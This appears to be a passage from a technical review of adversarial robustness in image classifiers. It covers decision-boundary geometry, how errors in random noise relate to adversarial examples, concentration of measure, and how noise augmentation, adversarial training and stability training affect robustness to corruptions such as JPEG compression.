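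The mathematical argument has a reversed inequality. It uses Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let L_C be the constant for compression, L_f the constant for the classifier's logit margin, and m the margin of the compressed image. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can then lower the margin by at most L_f L_C ‖δ‖, so the label cannot change until the length reaches

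m / (L_f L_C).

This value is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but the paper gives it as an upper bound. With the inequality corrected, a smaller margin lowers only the guaranteed minimum distance, and the boundary itself may not move. JPEG has no finite constant L_C in any case, because an arbitrarily small change can make a coefficient at a rounding threshold jump by a whole step.

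Compression may still bring images closer to the classifier's decision boundaries. One could test this directly by running the same minimal attack on each photograph and on its compressed version, then comparing how large a change each needed to alter the classifier's answer.

### How long a label persists under noise

Random noise can be used to compare the surroundings of natural and adversarial images without searching for the nearest boundary. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) classify many noisy copies of an image. They define the image's persistence as the largest standard deviation of noise up to which at least 70% of the copies keep the image's label. If the image is at distance r from a single flat boundary, noise of standard deviation σ flips the label with probability Φ(−r/σ). This probability reaches 30% when r/σ = 0.52, so the persistence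 is about 1.9r. A natural and an adversarial image at equal distances from such a boundary would therefore have the same persistence.

Bell and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs of goldfinches so that two networks would misclassify them. For VGG16, the average persistence was 0.0146 for the natural photographs and 0.0011 for the adversarial ones, a thirteenfold difference. For AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049.

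The adversarial images may simply have been closer to the boundary. But Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from an image of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", another bird. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero at the crossing and rise at the same rate on the other side. Instead, it was much lower on the adversarial side, and they conclude that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class.

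Another experiment supports the role of curvature. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) made adversarial versions of a handwritten digit with an attack that keeps the perturbation small, then classified 10,000 random points in a small cube centered on each version. Most of the points received the digit's true label. If the boundary were flat, at least half of the points would stay on the adversarial side, so being close to the boundary cannot by itself explain this result.

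*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compared how far natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images lie from the decision boundary. On average, the path from a natural image to its PGD adversarial version crossed the boundary 43% of the way along, so the attack went more than twice as far as it needed to. The adversarial images were also farther from the nearest boundary, at a distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27 for the natural images, as estimated with DeepFool. Yet noise shifted the scores of the adversarial images back towards the true class, and averages over many random directions showed that these images lay in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class.

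In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found that the boundary near natural images was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that it mostly curved away from the natural image. It therefore wraps around the adversarial image on the other side. Even a slight average curvature can greatly change the flip probability, so the classifier's answer could be stable for the natural image but easily changed for the adversarial one, although both are equally far from the boundary.

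The curved directions were largely the same for different images, and adversarial perturbations lay along them more than random noise did. Adversarial perturbations kept 60 to 64% of their length when projected onto 200 shared directions, compared with 25% for random noise.

However, adversarial images can also have higher persistence than natural ones, as Bell and colleagues found in very small networks for handwritten digits. In one of these networks, persistence averaged 0.93 for natural digits and 1.68 for adversarial ones. Such networks are hard to fool with a small change, so the attack had to change the digits a lot, and many ended up well inside the wrong class's region.

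An adversarial image that loses its adversarial label does not necessarily regain the true one. Bell and colleagues found that noise often moved adversarial images to a third class. Roth and colleagues found that under moderate noise the true class gained probability faster than any other, but generally did not become the top prediction. This fits the failure of the shuffled error in Dziugaite and colleagues' experiment. Cao and Gong's digits did recover their true labels, but the attack had pushed them barely across the boundary. When Cao and Gong used a majority vote over the random points as the prediction, that attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, but doubling the perturbation raised the success rate to as much as 64%.

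### Detecting attacks by their instability

Bell and colleagues suggest that persistence could help detect adversarial images, though they did not build a detector. Roth and colleagues had already built one on a similar idea. Their test adds noise to an image many times and measures how much each rival class's score rises relative to the predicted class's. It flags the image if any rival's average gain is unusually large compared with the gains typical of natural images. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% of PGD images and wrongly flagged 0.3 to 1.9% of natural ones.

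An attacker who knows about the test can look for a perturbation that also works under noise. Roth and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by averaging each attack step over 100 noisy copies. The detection rate fell from at least 94% against ordinary PGD to 71–81%, and the false alarm rate rose to 3–5%. Later researchers exposed further flaws in the test with an attack designed against it, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts.

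Ordinary compression can also make a classifier's answers unstable. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* describes a detector that crops each picture in three ways and records how the outputs of eight fake-image classifiers change. In the first tests, it separated attacked from unattacked fakes with 93% accuracy. But compressing 20 real pictures at qualities between 50 and 80 produced a pattern of changes that closely resembled that of attacked images. Noise and blur produced less similar patterns.

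The detector then failed on a competition's collection of 24,404 images. The researchers had to estimate each image's JPEG quality from the visible edges of its 8 by 8 blocks. The false alarm rate was 6.7% for images with an estimated quality of 90 or more, 43% for those between 60 and 70, and 87% for those below 50.

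## Whether errors in noise and adversarial examples have one cause

Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier's mistakes in random noise already imply that it has adversarial examples, which would make those examples less mysterious. In their account, the errors that an attacker finds close to the original image and the more distant errors that noise hits belong to the same error set, and the error rate in noise roughly determines how close the nearest error is.

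### From an error rate to a distance

The argument starts from the fact that classifiers get some noisy copies of many images wrong. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and tested it with noise at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, the network still misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand.

The next step assumes a flat decision boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, the flip-probability formula can be solved for the distance:

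r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, r is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, so an error rate that sounds harmless implies an error about 24 times closer than the noise.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, this error would be 2.33σ away. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with noise augmentation, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. Most results were close to that distance. However, each plotted point is a median over 50 images, which can hide exceptions, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

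The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, with its nearest known errors farther away than expected from its error rate in noise. Either its errors lay in more directions than they would behind a single flat boundary, or PGD missed some closer errors.

For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused an error about 1.7% of the time. A flat boundary would produce that error rate if it were 0.11 from the image, and PGD found an error at nearly that distance, 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies. Averaging cancels most of what the copies do not share, so the result was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, but the network still misclassified it. The misclassified copies therefore had a direction in common, as they would if they lay behind a single flat boundary.

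For another CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues report that 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as "frog", that a flat boundary would be 0.081 away, and that PGD found an error at 0.159. But an error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint. Either way, the predicted distance has the same order of magnitude as the one PGD found.

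### The panda's closer error

Ford and colleagues use the panda photograph as their ImageNet example. At σ = 0.08, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, the formula would place it about 0.25 from the original photograph. PGD found an image misclassified as a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction.

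However, PGD found a closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at a distance of 0.024 when it had no target class. That distance is only 0.3 standard deviations, so 38% of the noisy copies would cross the boundary if it were flat. Ford and colleagues do not report how many noisy copies became "indri", or the panda's total error rate in noise. If the figure was near 38%, the formula works for both classes and the poodle is a rarer error. If it was near zero, the nearest error is about ten times closer than we would estimate from the errors in noise.

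The second possibility seems more likely. A search with random noise would find an error that occurs 38% of the time long before one that occurs 0.1% of the time, and Ford and colleagues show the poodle error. But they may have had another reason to choose it.

Even a slight curve in the boundary could keep noise from reaching the closer error in most cases. If the boundary with "indri" bent away from the panda equally in all directions, an average curvature of 0.00045 would lower the flip probability from 38% to 0.1%. Over a distance of 31, the typical length of the noise, such a boundary would depart from a straight line by only 0.2. Ford and colleagues' two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary resembles a straight line, therefore can't rule out such curvature.

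### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also make an argument without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how small the boundary of a set with a given probability can be under a normal distribution.

Take all the noisy copies of one image, and let E be any error set that contains a share μ of them, with μ below 50%. The theorem implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

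−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. This is the same expression as before, and a flat boundary is the best case. Any other error set that contains the same share of the noisy copies is at least as close to the typical copy. More generally, the share of copies within a distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

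The theorem concerns distances to errors from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. The distance from the clean image could be much larger or much smaller. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is right about everything within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong about everything farther away, noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error about 1% of the time. The typical noisy copy is then only 0.17 from an error, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Conversely, a tiny region of errors could lie 0.001 from the clean image without noise ever landing in it. Inferring adversarial examples of clean images from errors in noise therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the error region, which is why the measurements matter.

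Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the theorem's limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running 200 steps of PGD from each copy. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the largest that the error rate allows. PGD can overestimate distances, so the true medians may be further below the limit.

A network must therefore make fewer errors in noise to become much more robust around noisy images. Even in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), its error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the typical noisy copy can be at a distance of 5 from the nearest error. On ImageNet, a change of that size can be almost imperceptible.

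### Failed defences and the MNIST exception

If adversarial examples and errors in noise share a cause, a defence that moves the decision boundary away from the images should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested this with several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, denoising, and random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only make errors harder to find. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so researchers could have detected this flaw with a simple noise test.

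A network trained to classify MNIST's handwritten digits is an exception to the pattern. Adversarial training made it robust to small changes in pixel values, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which blacks out scattered pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. It was more accurate than the ordinary network only when small random shifts distorted the digits (93.2% compared with 89.5%).

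The robust network appears to round each pixel to black or white, so a change below the threshold has no effect, however many pixels it covers. But Gaussian noise has no maximum size. If the threshold is 0.5, noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about one black pixel in 20 past it, and the network treats those pixels as fully white. The boundary around a digit is then shaped more like the surface of a box than a flat sheet, so the relation between noise and distance no longer holds. MNIST is unusually easy to reduce to black and white, but the example shows that a network can gain robustness to one kind of small perturbation while losing robustness to noise.

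### Easy attacks, rare errors in noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that, with the same geometry, a classifier can almost never err under random noise and still have a misclassified input very close to nearly every image.

Their first theorem assumes a flat boundary at distance r and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least r. The probability that such a perturbation changes the class is at most

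½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

When r is much smaller than R, this is approximately ½exp(−r²d/2R²), or ½exp(−r²/2σ²) with σ = R/√d. This expression is a standard upper bound on Φ(−r/σ), so the theorem describes the same flip probability that Ford and colleagues use. This probability falls exponentially with d because R stays fixed.

The result extends to whole collections of images in a simple model where two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly all images are about ε from the boundary. With ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, images typically lie between 0.04 and 0.06 from the boundary, and fewer than two in a million are on the wrong side. Random perturbations of length 1, about 20 times the typical distance to the boundary, change the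 class only about twice in 10,000 trials. Similar results hold for curved boundaries if they never depart too steeply from a plane.

To test this on real networks, Sutton and colleagues attacked each image and then tried 2,000 random perturbations, each no longer than a fixed multiple of the successful attack's length. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. On ImageNet, they used existing networks and 20,480 photographs. Attacks succeeded on 94.2% of the photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly and 97.1% of those that VGG19 classified correctly.

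The table gives the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error. The last column is our own calculation, not a result from Sutton and colleagues. It uses the flat-boundary formula and assumes that r equals the length of the attack.

| Images | Noise length divided by attack length | Share with at least one error | Flat-boundary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
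| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.6% | practically 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10 | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 10 | 1.4% | practically 0 |

The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign figures are medians over selected pairs of classes. Across all 45 pairs in CIFAR-10, the share at ten times the attack length ranged from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks, with a median of 29%.

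Random noise rarely causes errors in the ImageNet networks, as Sutton and colleagues emphasise. But it causes them far more often than it would if the decision boundary were flat and at the distance found by the attack. For ImageNet, the probability that a random perturbation would cross such a boundary is about 10⁻³²⁹, so none of the 20,480 photographs should have changed class.

### Why noise finds more errors than predicted

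The attack may have overestimated r. For each image, Sutton and colleagues tried 256 step lengths along a single direction, the one in which the loss initially rises fastest. They note that this gives an upper limit on r. A small overestimate has a large effect because the flip probability falls steeply with distance. On CIFAR-10, if the true r were 0.61 times the length of the attack, an image would have an even chance of at least one error in 2,000 tries, which would account for most of the 40.6%.

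Two of their CIFAR-10 images allow a more direct estimate:

- The attack on a photograph of a cat had a length of 1.94, and noise ten times as long caused an error in 83 of 2,000 trials. A flat boundary with that error rate would be 0.61 away, about a third of the attack's length.
- The attack on an aeroplane had a length of 0.39, and noise caused an error in 4 of 2,000 trials. This implies a distance of 0.20, about half of the attack's length.

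Overestimates of this size are plausible for such a simple attack, since even PGD's targeted search on the panda overestimated r about eightfold. On ImageNet, though, an even chance of an error would require the attack to have overestimated r about 11-fold. That seems unlikely for a typical photograph, but only 2.5% of the photographs need an explanation.

A boundary that curves towards the image would have the same effect. For the cat, the noise had a length of 19.4, and an average curvature of 0.007 would effectively bring a boundary at 1.94 down to 0.61. A boundary that stayed flat over such a distance would be surprising, since noise this strong changes some pixel values by more than the full range from black to white. However, the boundaries of Paiton and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks tended to curve away from the image. Those were different networks, but the finding favours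 the weak attack as the main explanation. Running a stronger attack on the same images would show which explanation is right.

The result of another experiment by Sutton and colleagues may also depend on the attack used. They retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of up to 0.1 per input value. For the network that tells aeroplanes from cars, the average length of a successful attack on test images fell from 1.25 to 0.69, although the share of images they could attack barely changed. The noise may have brought the boundary closer, or it may have smoothed the scores so that a single direction led more directly to a boundary that was already close. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training on noise does little against attacks, whereas Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit.

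### When noise does find the errors

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random noise easily reveals how close the boundary is. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball, with no gap between them, and the boundary is the flat cut where they meet. Most of the ball's volume lies within about 1/√d of the cut. As d grows, r therefore shrinks at the same rate as the σ of noise with a fixed length, so r/σ stays constant.

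The flip probability then provably stays above a positive constant however large d becomes. In high dimensions it is about 25% for perturbations as long as the ball's radius and 3% for perturbations a tenth as long. If the two halves are pulled apart, r can't fall below half the width of the gap. The ratio r/σ then grows with √d, so errors in noise disappear. The gap makes the classifier more robust, but tests that use only noise of that length will miss the remaining weakness.

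The two papers therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Ford and colleagues infer from errors in noise that there are also errors nearby, and Sutton and colleagues warn that nearby errors can exist even when tests with noise reveal none. Both conclusions follow from r/σ when the boundary is flat.

The two tests also use very different amounts of noise. For a flat boundary to give a 1% error rate, as in Ford and colleagues' test, the noise must be about 24 times as long as r on CIFAR-10 and 167 times as long on a 224 by 224 image. Sutton and colleagues use noise at most ten times as long as the attack. An ImageNet classifier can therefore easily pass Sutton and colleagues' test but fail Ford and colleagues' test with the same boundary.

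Their practical advice differs more. Ford and colleagues recommend measuring errors in noise because it is far easier than measuring r. Sutton and colleagues consider random sampling inefficient, since the number of samples needed to find one error grows exponentially with d. That growth disappears if the tester increases the length of the noise in proportion to √d. With σ = r/2.33, one sample in a hundred finds an error behind a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. But noise that strong moves the image a long way, so it could miss a small pocket of errors close by, and the panda's "indri" may be such a pocket. A high error rate in noise is therefore good evidence of nearby errors, but a low rate is only weak evidence of safety.

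### Concentration of measure in real image collections

The isoperimetric inequality is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency in high-dimensional distributions for nearly every point to be close to any set of reasonable size. Several theorists have used this tendency to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. If natural images were concentrated in this way and a classifier got 1% of them wrong, almost every other image would be close to a misclassified one.

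Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real image collections have this property. They searched for sets that contain a given share of the images but have few other images nearby. If such a set exists, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and be robust almost everywhere else. They built the sets from simple shapes, such as unions of balls, and checked them on images they had not used in the search.

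The table compares the best sets they found with adversarially robust classifiers from earlier research that had similar error rates on clean images. Each limit is the most that any single input value can change.

| Images and limit | Clean error rate, set found | Errors within the limit, set found | Errors under attack, actual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 53.0% |

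On MNIST, the classifier was close to the best the search found. On CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points, so the rest must have another cause.

The contrast is sharper for Euclidean distances. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 5.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and only 5.8% of the images lay within 0.49 of it. In Paiton and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, 98 of 100 correctly classified images were within 0.25 of a decision boundary. Natural images are evidently not concentrated enough to force errors that close.

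The search shows only that such error sets exist. No known training method produces a classifier with those errors, and learning one may be infeasible. Still, the result limits what the isoperimetric argument can explain. Noisy copies of one image are concentrated by construction, but photographs of different things are not, so a theorem about noisy copies cannot explain adversarial examples throughout a collection of clean photographs.

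### Features that the classifier leaves out

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that the gap between random and worst-case perturbations can't explain why neural networks are so much more fragile than they need to be, because even an ideal classifier tolerates much more random noise than adversarial perturbation.

One example uses d random points in d dimensions, each with its own class. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that assigns the class of the nearest known point withstands any perturbation shorter than about half that distance. Gao and colleagues prove that a network can label every point correctly and still change its answer after a perturbation whose length does not grow with d.

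Their explanation is that the network uses only part of the difference between classes. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance L apart, and a linear classifier's boundary passes midway between them. If the weight vector makes an angle θ with the line from one image to the other, the distance to the boundary is

r = ½L cos θ.

A classifier whose weights point along that line has r = ½L, the largest possible value. If cos θ is 0.1, the classifier still labels both images correctly, but an attacker can change a label by moving an image only a tenth as far.

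In small linear networks with 12 inputs, the theory predicted that r would average 0.33 of the ideal distance, and the measured average was 0.36. The evidence from MNIST is weaker. Gao and colleagues blanked out part of a handwritten 7 until a network labelled it 1, and used half the distance between the two versions as the ideal distance. They did this for five digits. The network's cos θ, which is the predicted fraction of the ideal distance, was between 0.22 and 0.33, but the attacks needed between 0.25 and 0.82. For four of the five digits, the measured fraction was more than twice the prediction. They suggest that their attack missed the shortest perturbation in two cases.

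The objection is compatible with Ford and colleagues' main result. According to Gao and colleagues, the ideal classifier tolerates random noise with a length on the order of d and adversarial perturbations on the order of √d, while the network tolerates only √d and a constant, respectively. The network is therefore worse by a factor of √d on both measures, and the ratio of noise tolerance to adversarial tolerance is on the order of √d for both classifiers. A badly oriented boundary lies close to the image, which makes both attacks and noise more effective. Ford and colleagues describe how the two kinds of error are related once the boundary is close, and Gao and colleagues offer a reason why it is close.

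### Between the average and the worst case

If noise and attacks measure the same boundary in different ways, a developer can also choose a standard between them. One such standard is probabilistic robustness, which is corruption robustness for a single image and a given distribution of random perturbations. The developer decides what share ρ of perturbations may cause an error. Setting ρ = 0 allows errors only for perturbations that together have zero probability, which is close to adversarial robustness.

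For a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, an image's distance r from the boundary must be at least −σΦ⁻¹(ρ) to keep the error rate at or below ρ. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of length 1 corresponds to a σ of 0.018. Keeping the error rate to one in a billion then requires a distance of about 0.11, whereas withstanding every perturbation of length 1 requires a distance of 1, about nine times as far. Allowing even a very small error rate can therefore make the task much easier in high dimensions.

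Similarly, the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that learning worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily many training examples and reduce accuracy on clean data. For some classes of problems, however, probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning and loses almost no accuracy, however small ρ is. This does not establish that classifying photographs belongs to one of those classes.

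Training can also target losses between the average and the worst case. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Robey and colleagues that minimises conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share of random perturbations. If that share is 100%, this is the average loss in noise. As the share shrinks, the method concentrates on the most harmful perturbations. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods on 229 networks and finds that adversarial training usually improves both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, while methods designed for probabilistic robustness sacrifice some adversarial robustness. This fits the geometry, because moving the nearest boundary away usually helps against noise too, but a network can reduce its errors in noise without removing a narrow region of errors near the image.

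Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect the two kinds of training mathematically. They derive a lower limit on probabilistic robustness from the overlap between two distributions, one concentrated near the image and the other on inputs with a high loss. Written out, the limit is

1 − (average loss in noise) / (smallest loss at any error).

The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. When the classifier is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss on noisy copies is 0.05, then at most about 7.2% of them can be misclassified.

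Raising this limit means lowering the average loss in noise, which is also the aim of noise augmentation. But this method trains on adversarial examples and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. With enough samples, the weights would exactly cancel the preference for harmful perturbations, and the training signal would match that of noise augmentation. With the small batches used in practice, they cancel it only partly, so the method remains a form of adversarial training. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in the experiments, and using the same weights in PGD training could also improve it.

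## What training and image handling can repair

A developer could try to change the three quantities in the formula Φ(−(r − μ)/s). Training moves the decision boundary, which changes its distance r from an image and usually also its direction. The direction determines how much of a compression error points towards the boundary on average (μ) and how much that amount varies (s). Image handling changes the error without moving the boundary.

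### Training on noise and on adversarial images

In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested both kinds of training on many types of corruption, with mixed results. On ImageNet, noise augmentation raised accuracy on JPEG-compressed photographs from 56.2% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy in simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10, they also tested an adversarially trained network. The JPEG column in the table is an average over five severity levels, and the last two columns give only the most severe level.

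| Training | JPEG | Severe contrast loss | Severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 90.0% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 82.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.4% | 55.3% | 44.2% |

Every kind of robustness training made classifiers better at handling compression but much worse at handling fog and low contrast. Adversarial training helped more against attacks than noise augmentation did.

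A larger r protects well against random noise but may not protect at all against a large, structured change. Lowering the contrast, for example, moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the change depends on the content of the picture. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that the most severe loss of contrast moves CIFAR-10 images a distance of 9.5 on average. Isotropic noise of that length has σ = 0.17, so raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut its flip probability from 28% to 0.2%. But if 10% of the contrast change points towards the boundary, it moves the image 0.95 that way, which is enough to cross the boundary at either value of r.

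This explains why a larger r might not help, but not why accuracy fell. Training probably also changed which patterns the networks rely on. Photographs contain little fine detail compared with their coarse patterns, so noise obscures the fine detail first, and training on noise encourages a network to rely on the coarse patterns. Fog and contrast loss change those patterns most, which may be why accuracy fell.

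The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. The most severe brightness change moves CIFAR-10 images farther than the most severe fog (13.0 compared with 10.2). Yet Kireev and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified 93.3% of the brightened images and 88.5% of the foggy ones, averaged over all severity levels.

Training also cannot simply raise r until it exceeds the size of every harmless corruption. Muthukumar and colleagues use a photograph of a rose hip to illustrate the problem. One change leaves the fruit recognisable, while another of the same size turns the picture into something else. A classifier that kept its answer under every change of that size would be wrong about the second picture.

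### How strong the training should be

Adversarial training works better against corruptions with small perturbations than with the larger ones commonly used to defend against attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the change to each input value. A limit of 1/255 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 74.5% to 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Stronger training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

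The choice of limit may explain a disagreement between studies. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially those with fog or low contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that this comparison used published networks without adjusting the perturbation size.

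They also compared adversarial training with noise augmentation, choosing the best strength for each. The corruption columns are averages over five severity levels.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | All corruptions | JPEG | Fog | Contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| Noise on every image, σ = 0.05 | 92.5% | 80.5% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 58.4% |
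| Noise on half the images, σ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 85.0% | 89.8% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Adversarial, length up to 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 90.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% |

Training on adversarial perturbations no longer than 0.1 raised accuracy under JPEG by 11 points, although the compression errors were 1.6 to 2.4 long on average. This is less surprising given the flip-probability formula, which shows that isotropic noise of length 2.4 (σ = 0.043) would cross a flat boundary at distance 0.1 only about 1% of the time.

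Noise augmentation can fail in a way that adversarial training avoids. If every training image carries noise with σ = 0.05, the network trains only on images about 2.8 away from the originals and may not learn to do well on closer ones. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network's loss was lowest when the test noise was almost as strong as the training noise, and higher when the noise was weaker or absent. Leaving half the training images clean largely solved the problem on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues had drawn a new σ for each image, which also exposes the network to weaker noise.

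Adversarial training helped much less on larger photographs. On 100 of ImageNet's classes, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Adding noise to half the training images raised that average to 55.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 83.8%. The test corruptions include several kinds of noise, so these averages favour training with noise.

### Robustness from early training and from the image encoder

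A network can also gain robustness to corruption without seeing noise or adversarial images during training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's internal responses to clean and corrupted images. In the first layers, the responses were most alike early in training and then drifted apart, which suggests that these layers become more sensitive to corruption as training continues.

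Yang and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5% by freezing the first layers early in training. A second remedy, resetting these layers later to their early weights and then training them slowly, raised it to 43.1%. A version with an improved training recipe reached 46.5%, but part of that gain may come from the recipe.

The robustness of models that combine vision and language depends heavily on the image encoder, the network that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built models around encoders that had been adversarially trained on very large collections of images and captions. Under strong attacks, these models were on average 11.7% more accurate at answering questions about pictures than models with earlier robust encoders.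 Their captions scored 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

Adversarial training of the combined model helped only if the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary encoder, it made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. Randomly altering the image before the model processed it made ordinary models about as robust as the adversarially trained ones, as long as the attacker did not know about the alterations. These results concern attacks, so it is unclear whether a robust encoder would also keep JPEG compression from changing the model's answers.

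### Stability training

Noise augmentation asks the network for the right answer on a noisy image, whereas stability training asks it for the same answer on both versions. Zheng, Song and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss:

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α D(x, x′).

Here x is a clean image, x′ is a copy with Gaussian noise, L₀ is the ordinary classification loss and α sets the weight of the new term. For classifiers, D compares the two sets of class probabilities:

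D(x, x′) = −Σ P(j | x) log P(j | x′),

where the sum runs over all classes j.

The ordinary loss applies only to the clean image. In a related task, ranking images by similarity, Zheng, Song and colleagues found that training directly on noisy copies lowered the network's score from 7,312 to 6,300 with σ = 0.1 and to 5,065 with σ = 0.2.

On ImageNet, stability training helped most under heavy compression. At JPEG quality 10, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. At quality 50 it rose only from 75.1% to 75.7%, and on the original photographs it hardly changed, from 77.8% to 77.9%. Zheng, Song and colleagues adjusted only the network's final layers, so the gain came from using the network's existing features differently.

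Cidon and colleagues adapted the method to differences between phones. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on Samsung photographs from their experiment and tried several sources for the second version of each image. They also tried two forms of D. One was relative entropy, a variant of the formula above that is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The other was the Euclidean distance between the inputs to the network's last layer. The table gives the remaining instability between the Samsung and the iPhone.

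| Second version of the image | Distance between internal values | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The matching iPhone photograph | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of 10 iPhone photographs of the same class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Simulated phone processing | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |

The simulated processing randomly changed hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality. It needs no photographs from a second phone, which makes it the most practical option for a developer who can't know which phones people will use.

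In experiments by Cidon and colleagues, the best version of stability training reduced instability by 46% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from 7.22% to 3.91%. They report that their methods reduced instability by up to about 75%, but they do not state the baseline. A 75% reduction to 3.91% implies a baseline of about 15.6%, close to the instability they had measured across all five phones. If that was the baseline, the comparison is unfair, because the 3.91% comes from only two phones.

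Even that figure may rest on few images. The percentages in the table differ by multiples of about 0.3 points, which suggests a test set of roughly 330 images. If so, the number of unstable images fell from 24 to 13, and the top two results in the first column differ by one image.

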